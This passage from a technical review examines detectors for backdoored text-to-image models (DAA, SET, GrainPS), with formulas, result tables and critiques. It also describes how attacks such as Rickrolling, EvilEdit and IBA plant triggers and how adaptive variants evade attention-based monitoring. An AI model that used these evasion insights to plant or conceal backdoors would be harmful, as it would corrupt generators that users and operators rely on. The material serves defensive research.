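In the benign prompt, EOS loses attention across the whole picture, and each word gains it only in its own half. The EOS map therefore changes more than the two word maps do on average, and the step contributes 0.200 − 0.141, or about +0.06. In the backdoored prompt, EOS loses hardly any attention, and most of the shift is between the two words, so the step contributes 0.040 − 0.082, or about −0.04. Three such steps in a row would give scores of roughly +0.18 for the benign prompt and −0.13 for the backdoored one.

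Real prompts show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In a plot of 5,700 benign and 5,700 backdoored prompts, most benign scores were above zero and most backdoored ones were below it. DAA-I flags prompts that score 0.00048 or less. The Frobenius norm has no sign, however, so the score can show that the EOS map changes slowly, but not whether the EOS token is gaining or losing attention.

The window that worked best on the training data began at step 3 and had a span of 2. With these settings, the paper's formula adds up three changes, but the timing figures are based on only five denoising steps, which are enough for two. The published code may differ slightly from the formula.

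### DAA-S: the maps as a connected system

Tokens compete for the same attention, so their maps do not really change independently. DAA-S tries to take account of this by treating the maps as a network. Each token is a node, and a line joins every pair of nodes. The weight of the line depends on how far apart the two maps are at that step, where dᵢⱼ is the Frobenius norm of their difference:

Wᵢⱼ = (d_max − dᵢⱼ) / (d_max − d_min)

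The most similar pair of maps in the prompt gets a weight of 1, and the least similar pair gets 0. In the benign toy prompt after its step, "cat" and "people" are 0.20 apart, so the weight between them is 1. EOS is 0.51 from both words, so its weight to each is 0. Because the formula rescales the distances at each step, the weights stay the same if all the distances shrink by the same factor. DAA-S therefore depends on the relative distances between maps and not on the overall spread that FTT measures.

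Each node also has a state xᵢ, a single number that changes over time according to

dxᵢ/dt = γᵢxᵢ + c · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

The first term pulls the state towards zero, because γᵢ is negative (−1 for ordinary tokens and −10 for EOS). The second term pulls the state towards those of the other nodes, and more strongly towards those of nodes with similar maps. The coupling strength c, which the researchers set to 1, scales the second term. In matrix form the equation is dX/dt = FX + cAX, where F holds the γ values and A holds the weights.

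DAA-S solves the equation numerically with a Runge–Kutta method, takes the change in each state from one step to the next, and compares EOS with the average of the other tokens as before:

DAA-S = Σₜ [ Δx_EOS(t) − 1/(L−1) · Σᵢ Δxᵢ(t) ]

The best window began at step 1 with a span of 5, and a prompt counts as backdoored if it scores 0.00150 or less. The attention maps affect this score only through the weights W, which makes it harder to interpret than the DAA-I score. The score also depends on the system's initial states. Wang and colleagues do not give these, but they cannot all be zero, because a system that starts with every state at zero stays there.

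The paper includes a proof that the system is stable. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that shows a system is settling down if it always decreases. Here the function is the sum of the squared states, V = Σᵢ xᵢ². Wang and colleagues prove that V decreases by examining the eigenvalues of the coupling matrix, but writing out the derivative gives the same result more directly:

dV/dt = 2 Σᵢ γᵢxᵢ² − 2c Σ Wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

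The second sum counts each pair of tokens once. Every γᵢ is negative and no weight is negative, so neither term can be positive, and the first is negative unless all the states are zero. V therefore keeps falling, and the states approach zero from any starting point. The paper's claim that the system settles within a finite time is slightly too strong, because the states get ever closer to zero without reaching it.

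The proof guarantees that the calculated values will not grow without limit. It gives no reason to expect backdoored prompts to score lower than benign ones, since it holds for any prompt and even for random weights, so tests are needed to show whether DAA-S separates the two. When the researchers plotted dV/dt for five attacks and for benign prompts, all six curves stayed below zero, as the proof requires. The curves moved most in roughly the first ten steps, which is consistent with the choice of an early window. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation*, by a different team, also places a trigger's effects in the early steps.

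### Results on five attacks

No public dataset existed for this purpose, so Wang and colleagues built one. They planted six backdoors with each of five attacks in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each attack, they used prompts for four of the backdoors for training and prompts for the other two for testing. They made a benign version of each backdoored prompt by removing the trigger. The finished dataset had 6,500 backdoored prompts and 6,500 benign ones.

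These pairs prevent a detector from succeeding by recognising the topic or style of the backdoored prompts, but they don't show how much of the signal comes from the backdoor and how much from the presence of an odd token. "A photo of tq dog sleeping" contains a meaningless fragment that its partner lacks, and that fragment might affect attention even in a clean model. Running the same triggers through a clean model would settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

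The filter that removed failed attacks kept a backdoored prompt only if its image scored closer to the attacker's target than to the prompt on both CLIP and BLIP, another image-and-text model. For class-specific attacks, this rule probably favours prompts whose altered object fills most of the image. An image of a zebra in a crowded street still matches much of a prompt about a dog in a crowded street, so the filter might remove that prompt even though the attack worked.

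| Attack | DAA-I F1 | DAA-I AUROC | DAA-S F1 | DAA-S AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 95.72% | 98.14% | 98.96% | 99.80% |
| VillanDiffusion | 95.16% | 99.20% | 96.51% | 99.49% |
| IBA | 56.69% | 95.11% | 66.67% | 97.54% |
| EvilEdit | 75.26% | 78.07% | 74.82% | 80.19% |
| BadT2I | 50.00% | 60.35% | 60.47% | 61.26% |
| Average | 74.57% | 86.17% | 79.49% | 87.67% |

These figures come from the spring 2025 preprint. In the accepted version, which covers six attacks, Wang and colleagues report an average F1 score of 79.27% and an average AUROC of 86.27%.

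The averages combine very different results. On the three universal backdoors, both versions ranked a backdoored prompt as more suspicious than a benign one at least 95% of the time. They did so about 80% of the time on EvilEdit and about 60% on BadT2I, which is not far above chance. In the plots of the scores, prompts from these two class-specific attacks also lie closest to the benign ones.

A detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 score of 66.7% on a test set with equal numbers of backdoored and benign prompts, from 50% precision and 100% recall. Neither version reached that score on BadT2I. DAA-S only matched it on IBA, despite an AUROC of 97.54%, because the threshold was a poor fit for that attack.

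The researchers chose that threshold on the training set, which contained examples of all five attacks, including IBA. They used one threshold for every attack, although the best threshold evidently differs between attacks. A defender facing an unfamiliar attack would be worse off, with no examples to tune on. The paper also gives no false positive rates, which an operator would need to estimate how many ordinary users would have their prompts wrongly flagged.

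### How much the settings matter

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with other tokens in place of EOS. The table gives the average AUROC over the five attacks.

| Token measured | DAA-I | DAA-S |
|---|---|---|
| EOS | 86.17% | 87.67% |
| Start token | 66.87% | 64.34% |
| Average of all tokens | 63.68% | 68.20% |

This is the paper's best evidence that the anomaly is specific to the EOS token. If triggers slowed attention for all tokens, the average over all tokens should have worked nearly as well.

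The choice of steps matters more for DAA-S than for DAA-I. On the training data, DAA-I had an F1 score of about 80% with most windows that began in the first four steps, and 83.13% with its best window. DAA-S reached 83.46% with its best window, but its score dropped sharply when the window began later. With windows starting at step 3, it scored 80.85% with a span of 1, 44.35% with a span of 2, and below 1% with any longer span. The researchers conclude that the anomaly is clearest early in generation. That may be true, but DAA-I lost only a few points with the same windows, so the drop probably has more to do with the state equation or the threshold than with the attention maps.

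Two other settings of DAA-S made less difference. The average AUROC stayed between 86.72% and 87.67% as the γ value for EOS varied from −0.5 to −15, and between 84.78% and 87.67% as the coupling strength varied from 0.5 to 10. For each setting, the researchers chose the value with the highest AUROC, using the same test scores that they report in the main results. This makes the reported average slightly optimistic, but the effect cannot be large because the alternatives differed so little. A coupling strength of 5 would have given a better average F1 score, 81.88%, and raised the F1 score on IBA from 66.67% to 80.26%.

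When the researchers measured the distance between maps with SSIM, which compares the structure of two images, instead of the Frobenius norm, the AUROC rose from 61.26% to 71.24% on BadT2I and from 80.19% to 85.55% on EvilEdit. But it fell from 97.54% to 83.37% on IBA, and the average F1 score dropped to 65.51%. They kept the Frobenius norm because its averages were higher. Still, the SSIM result suggests that the maps of class-specific backdoors contain more information than the standard DAA-S score captures.

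### Other prompts, models and attacks

Because the score is an average over tokens, the number of tokens should not affect it directly. To check, Wang and colleagues sorted Rickrolling prompts into four groups by length. DAA-S had an F1 score and an AUROC above 95% in every group, and both versions of DAA came close to 100% on prompts of more than 60 tokens. They suggest that the trigger has to overpower more words in a long prompt and so leaves a clearer trace. The padding explanation, if right, would also account for this trend, since a longer prompt is more likely to extend past the end of the target. The test covered only one universal attack, so the finding may not hold for class-specific ones.

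The number of denoising steps, which users often change to trade quality for speed, had little effect on the scores. From 10 to 200 steps, the scores of DAA-S stayed almost flat, while those of DAA-I varied somewhat more.

People combine model parts from different sources, so an attacker's text encoder can also end up in a different model. The researchers put a Rickrolling encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Realistic Vision V6, a heavily fine-tuned model, and kept the detector settings from version 1.4. DAA-I stayed above 80% and DAA-S above 90% on both measures, with a slight drop on Realistic Vision. All three models accept the same encoder, so the test did not cover generators with a different text encoder or drawing network.

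To see how the method handles attacks it was not tuned on, the researchers trained it on one attack at a time and tested it on all five. DAA-I gave similar results whichever attack it was trained on, and always did poorly on BadT2I. DAA-S averaged an AUROC of 90.26% when trained only on Rickrolling and 90.27% when trained only on VillanDiffusion, both higher than the 87.67% it reached when trained on all five. When trained on any one of the other three attacks, it did worse than DAA-I.

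These results overstate how well DAA transfers between attacks. Training DAA sets a window and a threshold, but AUROC depends only on the window. The results therefore show that a window chosen for one attack often suits another, but they don't test whether the threshold does. The IBA scores suggest that the threshold is harder to transfer.

### Stopping after a few steps

DAA can classify a prompt long before the image is finished. On an RTX 4090, DAA-I needed five denoising steps and 0.32 seconds per prompt, and DAA-S needed six steps and 0.41 seconds. These times are about 10% and 13% of what FTT takes with its full 50 steps. Solving the state equation accounts for 39 milliseconds of DAA-S's time, while the DAA-I calculation takes 0.27 milliseconds. If the prompt passes, the model can continue from the step it has reached. Otherwise, the operator can stop there, which saves about nine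 tenths of the computation and avoids generating the unwanted image.

### An attacker who knows about the detector

Wang and colleagues also tested DAA against an attacker who knows that it monitors the EOS token. They modified EvilEdit to disturb that token's attention less and compared the result with the original attack.

| Attack | Attack success rate | DAA-I AUROC | DAA-S AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
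| Original EvilEdit | 80% | 78.55% | 85.95% |
| Modified EvilEdit | 56% | 74.25% | 82.83% |

The modification reduced the attack's success rate by 24 percentage points but lowered the detection AUROC by only three or four points. Both backdoored models generated images from benign prompts about as well as the clean model did, so image quality would not have revealed either backdoor. The detection scores for both attacks count only prompts on which the attack worked, so the modified attack's failures did not make it look easier or harder to detect.

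The result is encouraging, but it comes from one modification of one attack, designed by the detector's own developers. EvilEdit changes the model in one quick calculation, which leaves little room for adjustment. An attack that trains the model over many steps could be optimized for evasion as well as for its target, as IBA was against earlier detectors. BadT2I dates from 2023 and could not have been designed with DAA in mind, yet it already evades DAA more successfully than the modified EvilEdit does.

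## Scaling attention to see how the model responds

FTT, CDA and DAA read the attention maps without changing how the model generates the image. SET, a detector that appeared in April 2026, multiplies the attention scores by several factors in turn and measures how much the output of the attention layers changes each time. Its developers found that the output changes differently for backdoored prompts than for benign ones, an effect they call "Cross-Attention Scaling Response Divergence".

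Detectors for image classifiers used this idea first. *SCALE-UP* (2023) amplifies the pixel values of an input image, while *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues) amplifies the model's parameters. In both cases, the classifier's prediction stays more consistent for a backdoored image than for a benign one. The defender therefore knows in advance which response is suspicious, unlike with SET, where a trigger can make the response either stronger or weaker.

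### What the factor does to attention

SET multiplies a cross-attention layer's scores, S = QKᵀ / √d, by a factor λ before the softmax:

R(λ) = softmax(λS) · V

With λ = 1, the layer works normally. A smaller λ spreads the attention more evenly over the tokens, and a larger one concentrates it on the tokens with the highest scores. Unlike the attention maps, the output R also depends on V, which could help detect EvilEdit, an attack that alters both K and V.

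SET's developers illustrate the reaction with one image region and two tokens. The tokens have scores a and b, weights p₁ and p₂, and values v₁ and v₂, which are single numbers here. The output is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂, and its rate of change at λ = 1, the sensitivity, is

dR/dλ = p₁ · p₂ · (a − b) · (v₁ − v₂)

If the scores are equal, a − b is zero and scaling changes nothing. If one token already has nearly all the attention, p₁ · p₂ is close to zero and scaling shifts little attention. If both tokens carry the same value, the output stays the same however much the attention shifts. The next table also gives the exact change in output for three of the factors that SET uses, with v₁ − v₂ set to 1.

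| Score gap a − b | Weight p₁ at λ = 1 | Sensitivity at λ = 1 | Change at λ = 0.2 | Change at λ = 7 | Change at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.04 | +0.25 | +0.43 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.21 | −0.28 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.07 | −0.29 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Multiplying the scores by a factor below 1 changes attention most where one token dominates, while a factor above 1 changes it most where the scores are close but unequal, because it turns a slight preference into a strong one. When the top score leads by 2 or more, a factor of 7 already gives that token practically all the attention, so raising the factor to 20 changes almost nothing.

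### What the theorem proves

SET's developers support the method with a theorem about a single layer at a single denoising step. Let D(λ) be the mean squared difference between R(λ) and R(1), averaged over a group of prompts. Near λ = 1, the output changes by roughly λ − 1 times its sensitivity, so

D(λ) ≈ Γ · (λ − 1)²

where Γ is the group's average squared sensitivity. If Γ differs between backdoored and benign prompts, their average curves differ for every λ close enough to 1.

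The derivation is sound, but it assumes that a backdoor changes Γ and gives no reason why it should. The same theorem would apply to any two groups of prompts with different sensitivities, such as portraits and landscapes. It also concerns averages, so its condition would hold if Γ were 0.040 for benign prompts and 0.041 for backdoored ones, even though the scores of individual prompts could overlap almost completely.

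SET's factors, from 0.2 to 20, are also far from 1. In the two-token case with a gap of 2, the approximation predicts a squared change of about 16 at λ = 20, while the true value is 0.014. The factor can even affect which pair changes more. At λ = 1, the pair with a gap of 2 is three times as sensitive as the pair with a gap of 4, but at λ = 0.2 the pair with a gap of 4 changes slightly more. The developers acknowledge that the approximation need not be accurate at their factors, and describe using these factors as a practical way to strengthen the difference.

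The theorem also does not establish whether benign or backdoored prompts react more. A trigger that draws nearly all the attention to one token would reduce the sensitivity, while one that creates a moderate preference among evenly matched tokens would increase it. SET therefore has to learn how benign prompts react and flag large departures in either direction.

### From reactions to a boundary

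SET measures the output of the cross-attention layers that divide the picture into a 16 by 16 grid, in both the "down" blocks of the U-Net, which compress the latent representation, and the "up" blocks, which expand it again. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has five such layers. For each prompt, SET compares their normal output in the first five denoising steps with their output under the scaling factors 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20. Each combination of factor, step and layer gives one number, the mean squared difference between the scaled and the normal output. The resulting 125 numbers (5 × 5 × 5) form the response-shift vector f.

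SET also scales the scores in the U-Net's self-attention layers, through which regions of the image exchange information, so that the disturbance can spread further. It takes no measurements in these layers.

Each step needs one normal pass through the U-Net and five scaled ones, so the probe takes about 30 passes per prompt. Generating a picture in 50 steps takes 100 passes. The 25 scaled passes don't contribute to the picture, so SET adds roughly a quarter to the computation for a benign image. The operator can reject a backdoored prompt before the picture is finished.

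SET runs the probe on 1,000 benign prompts to learn what normal reactions look like. It subtracts the benign mean from each of the 125 numbers and divides by the benign standard deviation. Without this standardisation, the factors that cause the largest changes would dominate. A small neural network, the encoder, then processes the standardised numbers from each layer separately, takes the mean and standard deviation of the results across layers, and compresses these into a short vector z.

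The remaining task is to draw a boundary around the benign vectors. SET first finds a centre c by averaging them, dropping the few that lie farthest away, and averaging the rest. It then keeps c fixed while it trains the encoder and the radius r to minimise

r² + 1/(νN) · Σᵢ max(0, ‖zᵢ − c‖² − r²)

where N is the number of benign prompts. The first term makes the sphere small, and the second penalises benign prompts that fall outside it. SET flags a new prompt if ‖z − c‖² is greater than r².

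This is one-class learning, in which the training data contain only normal examples. The objective comes from Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD), a general method for finding anomalies. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Deep One-Class Classification* and proved that ν limits the share of training examples outside the sphere. Suppose N is 1,000 and ν is 0.05, so νN is 50. Reducing r² by a small amount lowers the first term by that amount and raises the second by one fiftieth of it for every prompt outside. Shrinking the sphere therefore lowers the objective until about 50 prompts, or 5%, are outside. The false positive rate on new prompts will be similar only if those prompts resemble the reference prompts.

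The earlier detectors rely on examples of attacks to set their thresholds or train their classifiers. SET avoids this by using one-class learning, which needs only clean prompts and the suspicious model. Since the reactions depend on the model, a defender would normally have to repeat the training for each new model they download.

Deep SVDD's encoder can reduce the objective to zero by mapping every input to the centre, but it then detects nothing. Ruff and colleagues call this known weakness "hypersphere collapse" and proved that it can happen if the centre is free to move during training, or if the network's layers add constant terms that let it ignore its input. Fixing the centre, as SET does, prevents only the first cause. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse among the method's main problems and adds that the centre and radius are only heuristic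 estimates. A partial collapse would also do harm, because an encoder that squeezes benign prompts together can discard the differences that distinguish a trigger.

### Results on five attacks

SET's developers tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts based on captions from MS-COCO, a public image collection. Half of the prompts contained a trigger, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

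| Attack | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99.6% | 96.9% |
| BadT2I | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| EvilEdit | 83.4% | 65.1% |
| IBA | 92.9% | 64.9% |
| Average | 95.1% | 84.8% |

On the first three attacks, SET made few mistakes. On IBA it ranked the prompts well, with an AUROC of 92.9%, but its accuracy was only 64.9%, so the learned radius must have been a poor fit. If the scores of benign and backdoored prompts followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 85%. That is about 20 percentage points higher than with the learned radius, which the developers present as an advantage over a threshold set by hand. If SET wrongly flagged 5% of the benign prompts, it caught only about 35% of the backdoored ones.

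The high AUROC on IBA is still notable because that attack was designed to leave no trace in attention. *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains the text encoder with an extra penalty for differences between the attention maps of backdoored and benign prompts. The penalty compares covariance matrices of the maps, much like the ones CDA uses. But it covers only the maps at normal strength, so the training doesn't force the two groups to react alike when λ changes, which may be why SET can still tell them apart. An attacker who knew about SET could add the reactions to scaling to the penalty.

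### How fragile the settings are

The developers also changed one setting at a time and measured the average AUROC again. With the default settings it was 95.1%.

| Setting | Default | AUROC with other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Benign reference prompts | 1,000 | 600: 37.8%; 800: 61.8%; 1,200: 44.5%; 1,500: 70.1% |
| Denoising steps | First five | 1: 14.3%; 3: 42.0%; 7: 68.3%; 9: 30.8% |
| Scaling factors | Two below 1, three above | All below 1: 34.3%; all above 1: 77.6% |
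| Self-attention scaling | On | Off: 33.8% |
| U-Net blocks | Down and up | Down: 57.9%; up: 56.0%; middle: 53.9%; all: 64.7% |
| Position of λ and output measured | Before softmax, with V | Before, without V: 37.5%; after, with V: 45.7%; after, without V: 42.6% |

None of the eighteen alternatives exceeded 77.6%, and ten fell below 50%. Some of these drops clearly occur because λ, when applied after the softmax, only multiplies the layer's output by a constant. The squared difference is then (λ − 1)² times the output's mean square, and standardisation removes the (λ − 1)². At any one layer, five values of λ would therefore provide little more information than one.

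The results for the number of reference prompts are much harder to explain. The developers suggest that fewer than 1,000 prompts represent normal reactions too poorly, while more than 1,000 add variety and enlarge the benign region. If so, 1,500 prompts should do worse than 1,200, but they did much better. A larger region would also mainly affect the threshold, and AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

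Unstable training is a more likely explanation. Each run starts from different random weights and may use a different sample of prompts, and the ablation gives only one result per setting. Repeating each run would show how much of the variation is due to chance. Ruff and colleagues ran each of their own experiments ten times, and the standard deviation for this type of objective never exceeded five percentage points. SET's AUROC changed by more than 50 points when the number of prompts rose from 1,000 to 1,200. Either its training is far less stable than theirs, or the default settings happened to suit these five attacks unusually well.

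The figures for the denoising steps are ambiguous, since SET's developers do not make clear whether "3" means the first three steps or only the third. On either reading, a small change in the steps used removes most of the signal. The developers argue that the text shapes the picture most strongly in the early steps, but that the very first steps are too unstable to work across attacks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern with a different measure in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*. They trained a model to predict how generation normally moves from one step to the next, and its errors revealed triggers best in steps 16 to 30 and worst in steps 1 to 15. The best steps to examine evidently depend on what the detector measures, so a general rule that triggers are easiest to detect early cannot justify SET's window.

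The lowest AUROC in the ablation, 14.3%, means that backdoored prompts tend to lie closer to the centre than benign ones, the reverse of what the score assumes. This could happen if backdoored prompts react more uniformly than benign ones, which would put their vectors near the middle of the benign cloud, where SET treats them as especially normal. But a defender with no backdoored prompts cannot know that the score needs to be flipped.

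The same difficulty affects every other setting. *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks* (2023) describes this as a general problem for anomaly detectors, because their performance depends on settings that cannot be checked without labelled anomalies. A low training loss can accompany poor detection, so it cannot replace those labels. A defender who downloads an unknown model can measure how many clean prompts SET flags, but not whether it ranks prompts containing triggers above them. SET's developers could compare settings by their results on known attacks, so the default settings depend on attack examples even though the training does not.

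A defender can partly solve this by planting a known backdoor in a clean copy of the same kind of model and tuning SET on that. The defender would at least notice a reversed score. However, settings that work for a planted Rickrolling backdoor may not work for whatever backdoor the downloaded model contains.

### A test by another team

*TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, September 2026) compared SET with its own detector on fifteen attack settings. It also used 1,000 benign prompts as the reference set, and tested each model with 500 backdoored and 500 benign prompts. The table shows nine of these settings.

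| Attack | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, patch in the corner | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| VillanDiffusion, first setting | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| Rickrolling, preset picture | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| VillanDiffusion, second setting | 92.4% | 80.0% |
| IBA | 88.3% | 65.8% |
| Rickrolling, added attribute | 86.5% | 62.4% |
| Personalization | 74.6% | 32.6% |
| BadT2I, sentence as trigger | 67.5% | 15.6% |
| EvilEdit | 64.1% | 34.2% |

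SET averaged an AUROC of 79.5% over all fifteen settings, well below the 95.1% in its developers' tests. Part of the gap comes from the wider choice of attacks. The AUROC ranged from 56.2% to 75.3% on four settings from the newer attacks MasqLoRA and PoisonLoRA, which hide the backdoor in a LoRA file. But SET also did worse on attacks that appear in both studies, most clearly on EvilEdit, where the AUROC fell from 83.4% to 64.1%.

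SET nevertheless stayed above 50% on all fifteen settings, including attacks that its developers had not used, so its success with 1,000 reference prompts in the ablation was not a single lucky run. Like DAA, it reliably recognised triggers that impose a preset picture and often missed those that replace one kind of object.

The IBA result supports the view that the learned radius was at fault in the original test. Liu and Zhang measured a lower AUROC than SET's developers had, but their recall of 65.8% and false positive rate of 7.6% correspond to an accuracy of about 79%, compared with 64.9% in the original test. Accuracy rose despite the weaker ranking because the threshold was better.

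On average, SET caught 52.2% of the backdoored prompts and wrongly flagged 8.4% of the benign ones. If ten out of 10,000 prompts were backdoored, it would catch about five of them and reject around 840 harmless requests.

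## Shifts in word meaning within text-embedding space

T2IShield, DAA and SET all examine attention and have trouble detecting EvilEdit, which changes the meaning of one phrase without changing the rest of the image. Fine-grained Prompt Screening (GrainPS), which Xu and colleagues presented at IJCAI 2025, looks for this change in the keys and values, so it can classify a prompt without generating an image.

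### Why a backdoored prompt can look ordinary

A simpler test would collect the text embeddings of many benign prompts and flag any new prompt whose embedding lies far from all of them. Struppek and colleagues' Rickrolling attack would probably evade this test, because it trains the encoder to move a backdoored prompt's embedding onto that of the target prompt, such as "a white teapot", while leaving benign embeddings unchanged.

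Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Backdoored prompts had an average similarity of 0.89 to the target when the tampered encoder processed them, compared with 0.22 for a clean encoder. For benign prompts, the two encoders produced nearly identical embeddings, with a similarity of 0.98.

A backdoored prompt about boats on a lake therefore lands close to an ordinary request for a teapot. Its position is normal in itself but wrong for the words the user typed, which makes it a relative outlier rather than an absolute outlier, a point far from all normal points. This is an inference from the training method, and the match with the target is not perfect. The similarity was much lower for long, elaborate target prompts, so a sensitive test might still find something odd about the position.

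Backdoors in the U-Net, such as those of VillanDiffusion, BadT2I and EvilEdit, leave even less evidence in the text embeddings, because a backdoored prompt has exactly the same embedding as it would in a clean model.

In other kinds of model, backdoored inputs can be absolute outliers. *Patronus* (2025) describes backdoors in pre-trained language models that place triggered inputs in a dense region far from clean ones. An attacker can use an empty region of such a model's embedding space if a classifier trained later will give it a meaning. In a text-to-image model, the U-Net is already trained to interpret embeddings, so an attacker who changes only the text encoder has to choose a position that the U-Net can turn into an image. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that a trigger in a classifier's poisoned training data is just another feature, and that inputs containing it need not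 be outliers.

Backdoored prompts are easier to recognise in a group than individually. When Struppek and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 1,000 benign prompts and 100 prompts with various triggers, the backdoored prompts formed a tight cluster around each target. An operator could look for differently worded prompts that have nearly the same embedding. But this requires several uses of the same trigger, and by then the first unwanted images would already have reached users.

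### Comparing a noun with its phrase

GrainPS tests each prompt separately by checking whether any word changes the meaning of a noun more than it should. It first uses spaCy, a language-processing program, to label parts of speech and pick out the object words, which determine the main content of the picture. It then pairs every word in the prompt with every object word. The earlier example, "a beautiful cat walking among people", has six words, two of which are object words ("cat" and "people"), so there are twelve pairs.

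For each pair, GrainPS encodes the two-word phrase and the object word as separate prompts. It multiplies both embeddings by the key and value matrices of each cross-attention layer and averages the cosine similarity of the results:

Sim_CA(w, o) = (1/L) · Σₗ cos(Wₗ c(w o), Wₗ c(o))

Here w is the word, o is the object word, c( ) is the text embedding, Wₗ is the key and value matrices of layer l, and L is the number of layers. In a clean model, "beautiful cat" and "cat" have very similar projections. A backdoor that makes "beautiful cat" produce a zebra makes these projections less similar, which Xu and colleagues call "Semantics Misalignment". The measure can detect a wrong embedding or wrong key and value matrices, so it covers both Rickrolling and EvilEdit.

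Harmless words can also change a noun's meaning a great deal. A motorcycle store has little in common with a general store, and the two phrases have quite different projections even in a clean model. GrainPS therefore measures how similar the same two phrases are according to BERT, a separate language model that the attacker has not touched, and subtracts the result:

SA(w, o) = Sim_CA(w, o) − Sim_BERT(w, o)

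The semantics alignment score is the difference between how much a word changes a noun's meaning in BERT and how much it does so in the image model. It is low only if the change is much larger in the image model. NaviT2I, a detector based on neuron activity, also corrects for a word's normal effect on meaning.

The following numbers are invented to show how the score works.

| Phrase and noun | Model | Sim_CA | Sim_BERT | SA |
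|---|---|---|---|---|
| "beautiful cat", "cat" | Clean | 0.85 | 0.92 | −0.07 |
| "beautiful cat", "cat" | Backdoored | 0.50 | 0.92 | −0.42 |
| "beautiful people", "people" | Backdoored | 0.83 | 0.90 | −0.07 |
| "motorcycle store", "store" | Clean | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.20 |

Before the subtraction, the trigger phrase and the motorcycle store both have a similarity of 0.50, so no threshold could tell them apart. Afterwards, a threshold between −0.20 and −0.42 separates them. But if a trigger is a meaningless fragment that also lowers the similarity in BERT, the subtraction removes part of the signal and can make the trigger harder to detect.

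To set the threshold, Xu and colleagues scored all the pairs from 1,000 clean MS-COCO captions and averaged the lowest 5% of scores. They used the result, −0.29, for every attack. The threshold evidently depends little on the number of captions. In a separate comparison, they report −0.291 for ten captions, −0.275 for 1,000 (slightly different from the value they used) and −0.276 for 10,000.

Some benign pairs will score below such a threshold because it lies inside the benign range. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 2% of benign pairs would fall below it, and a ten-word caption with three nouns has thirty pairs. GrainPS therefore counts each word's low scores across all the object words, and counts a low score double if the word is next to the object word in the prompt. A single low score for two words far apart is not enough to flag the prompt.

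In the example, "beautiful" has a low score with "cat" and a normal one with "people". Since it stands next to "cat", its count is 2. According to the paper, GrainPS flags a prompt when the count exceeds 2, so this prompt would pass. But many class-specific triggers affect only one neighbouring noun, and GrainPS could hardly have caught about 90% of them under that rule. In practice, a count of 2 is probably enough to flag a prompt.

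A universal trigger can reach the limit without being next to a noun. In "a small dog on a sofa drinking latte", the trigger "latte" would distort both "dog" and "sofa", and the two low scores would bring its count to 2. In either case, the word with the high count is the suspected trigger, so GrainPS doesn't need a separate search to find it.

### Results on four attacks

Xu and colleagues tested GrainPS on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six backdoored models for each of four attacks. They used 300 clean MS-COCO captions and 300 backdoored prompts per model. The last two columns show how well GrainPS and T2IShield's binary search identified the trigger.

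| Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 score | T2IShield F1 | Trigger found, F1 | T2IShield trigger found, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 99.1% | 94.5% | 96.7% | 87.7% | 96.7% | 79.1% |
| VillanDiffusion | 94.2% | 92.0% | 93.1% | 73.7% | 93.1% | 91.1% |
| Personalization | 91.0% | 86.9% | 88.4% | 20.4% | 87.5% | 9.4% |
| EvilEdit | 84.0% | 90.6% | 86.9% | 36.0% | 83.6% | 0.0% |

GrainPS did somewhat worse on the two class-specific attacks than on the universal ones, but T2IShield failed on them almost completely. T2IShield's search never found the EvilEdit trigger, as expected of a method that cuts trigger phrases in half. UFID detects backdoors by adding random phrases to the prompt and checking whether the images stay the same. It did better than GrainPS on VillanDiffusion, with an F1 score of 98.4%, but scored 5.9% on EvilEdit because the added phrases still changed the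 picture around the zebra.

The precision and recall figures imply false positive rates of roughly 1% for Rickrolling, 6% for VillanDiffusion, 9% for Personalization and 17% for EvilEdit. The threshold was the same for all four attacks, and all the benign prompts were MS-COCO captions, so tampering with the models may also have lowered the scores of some harmless phrases. EvilEdit changes the key and value matrices that every phrase passes through, which could explain why it caused the most false alarms, although chance differences between the captions may have contributed.

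Xu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how much each one helped. In the table of results, the full method's scores match its scores for finding the trigger, so the table probably shows localisation rather than detection.

| Attack | Full method | Any low score counts | Without BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| VillanDiffusion | 93.1% | 86.1% | 93.2% |
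| Personalization | 87.5% | 79.5% | 85.4% |
| EvilEdit | 83.6% | 73.7% | 79.4% |

The counting rule helped more than the BERT correction on every attack except Rickrolling. The BERT correction made the biggest difference on EvilEdit and none on VillanDiffusion. In ordinary captions, words like "motorcycle" are apparently a smaller problem than isolated low scores.

GrainPS took 11.8 seconds per prompt, compared with 13.1 for T2IShield and 18.7 for UFID. That is surprisingly slow for a method that generates no image. Each pair needs its own pass through the text encoder and BERT, and the number of pairs grows with the prompt's length and number of nouns. The hardware may also have been slow, since Wang and colleagues needed only 3.2 seconds for T2IShield in 2025.

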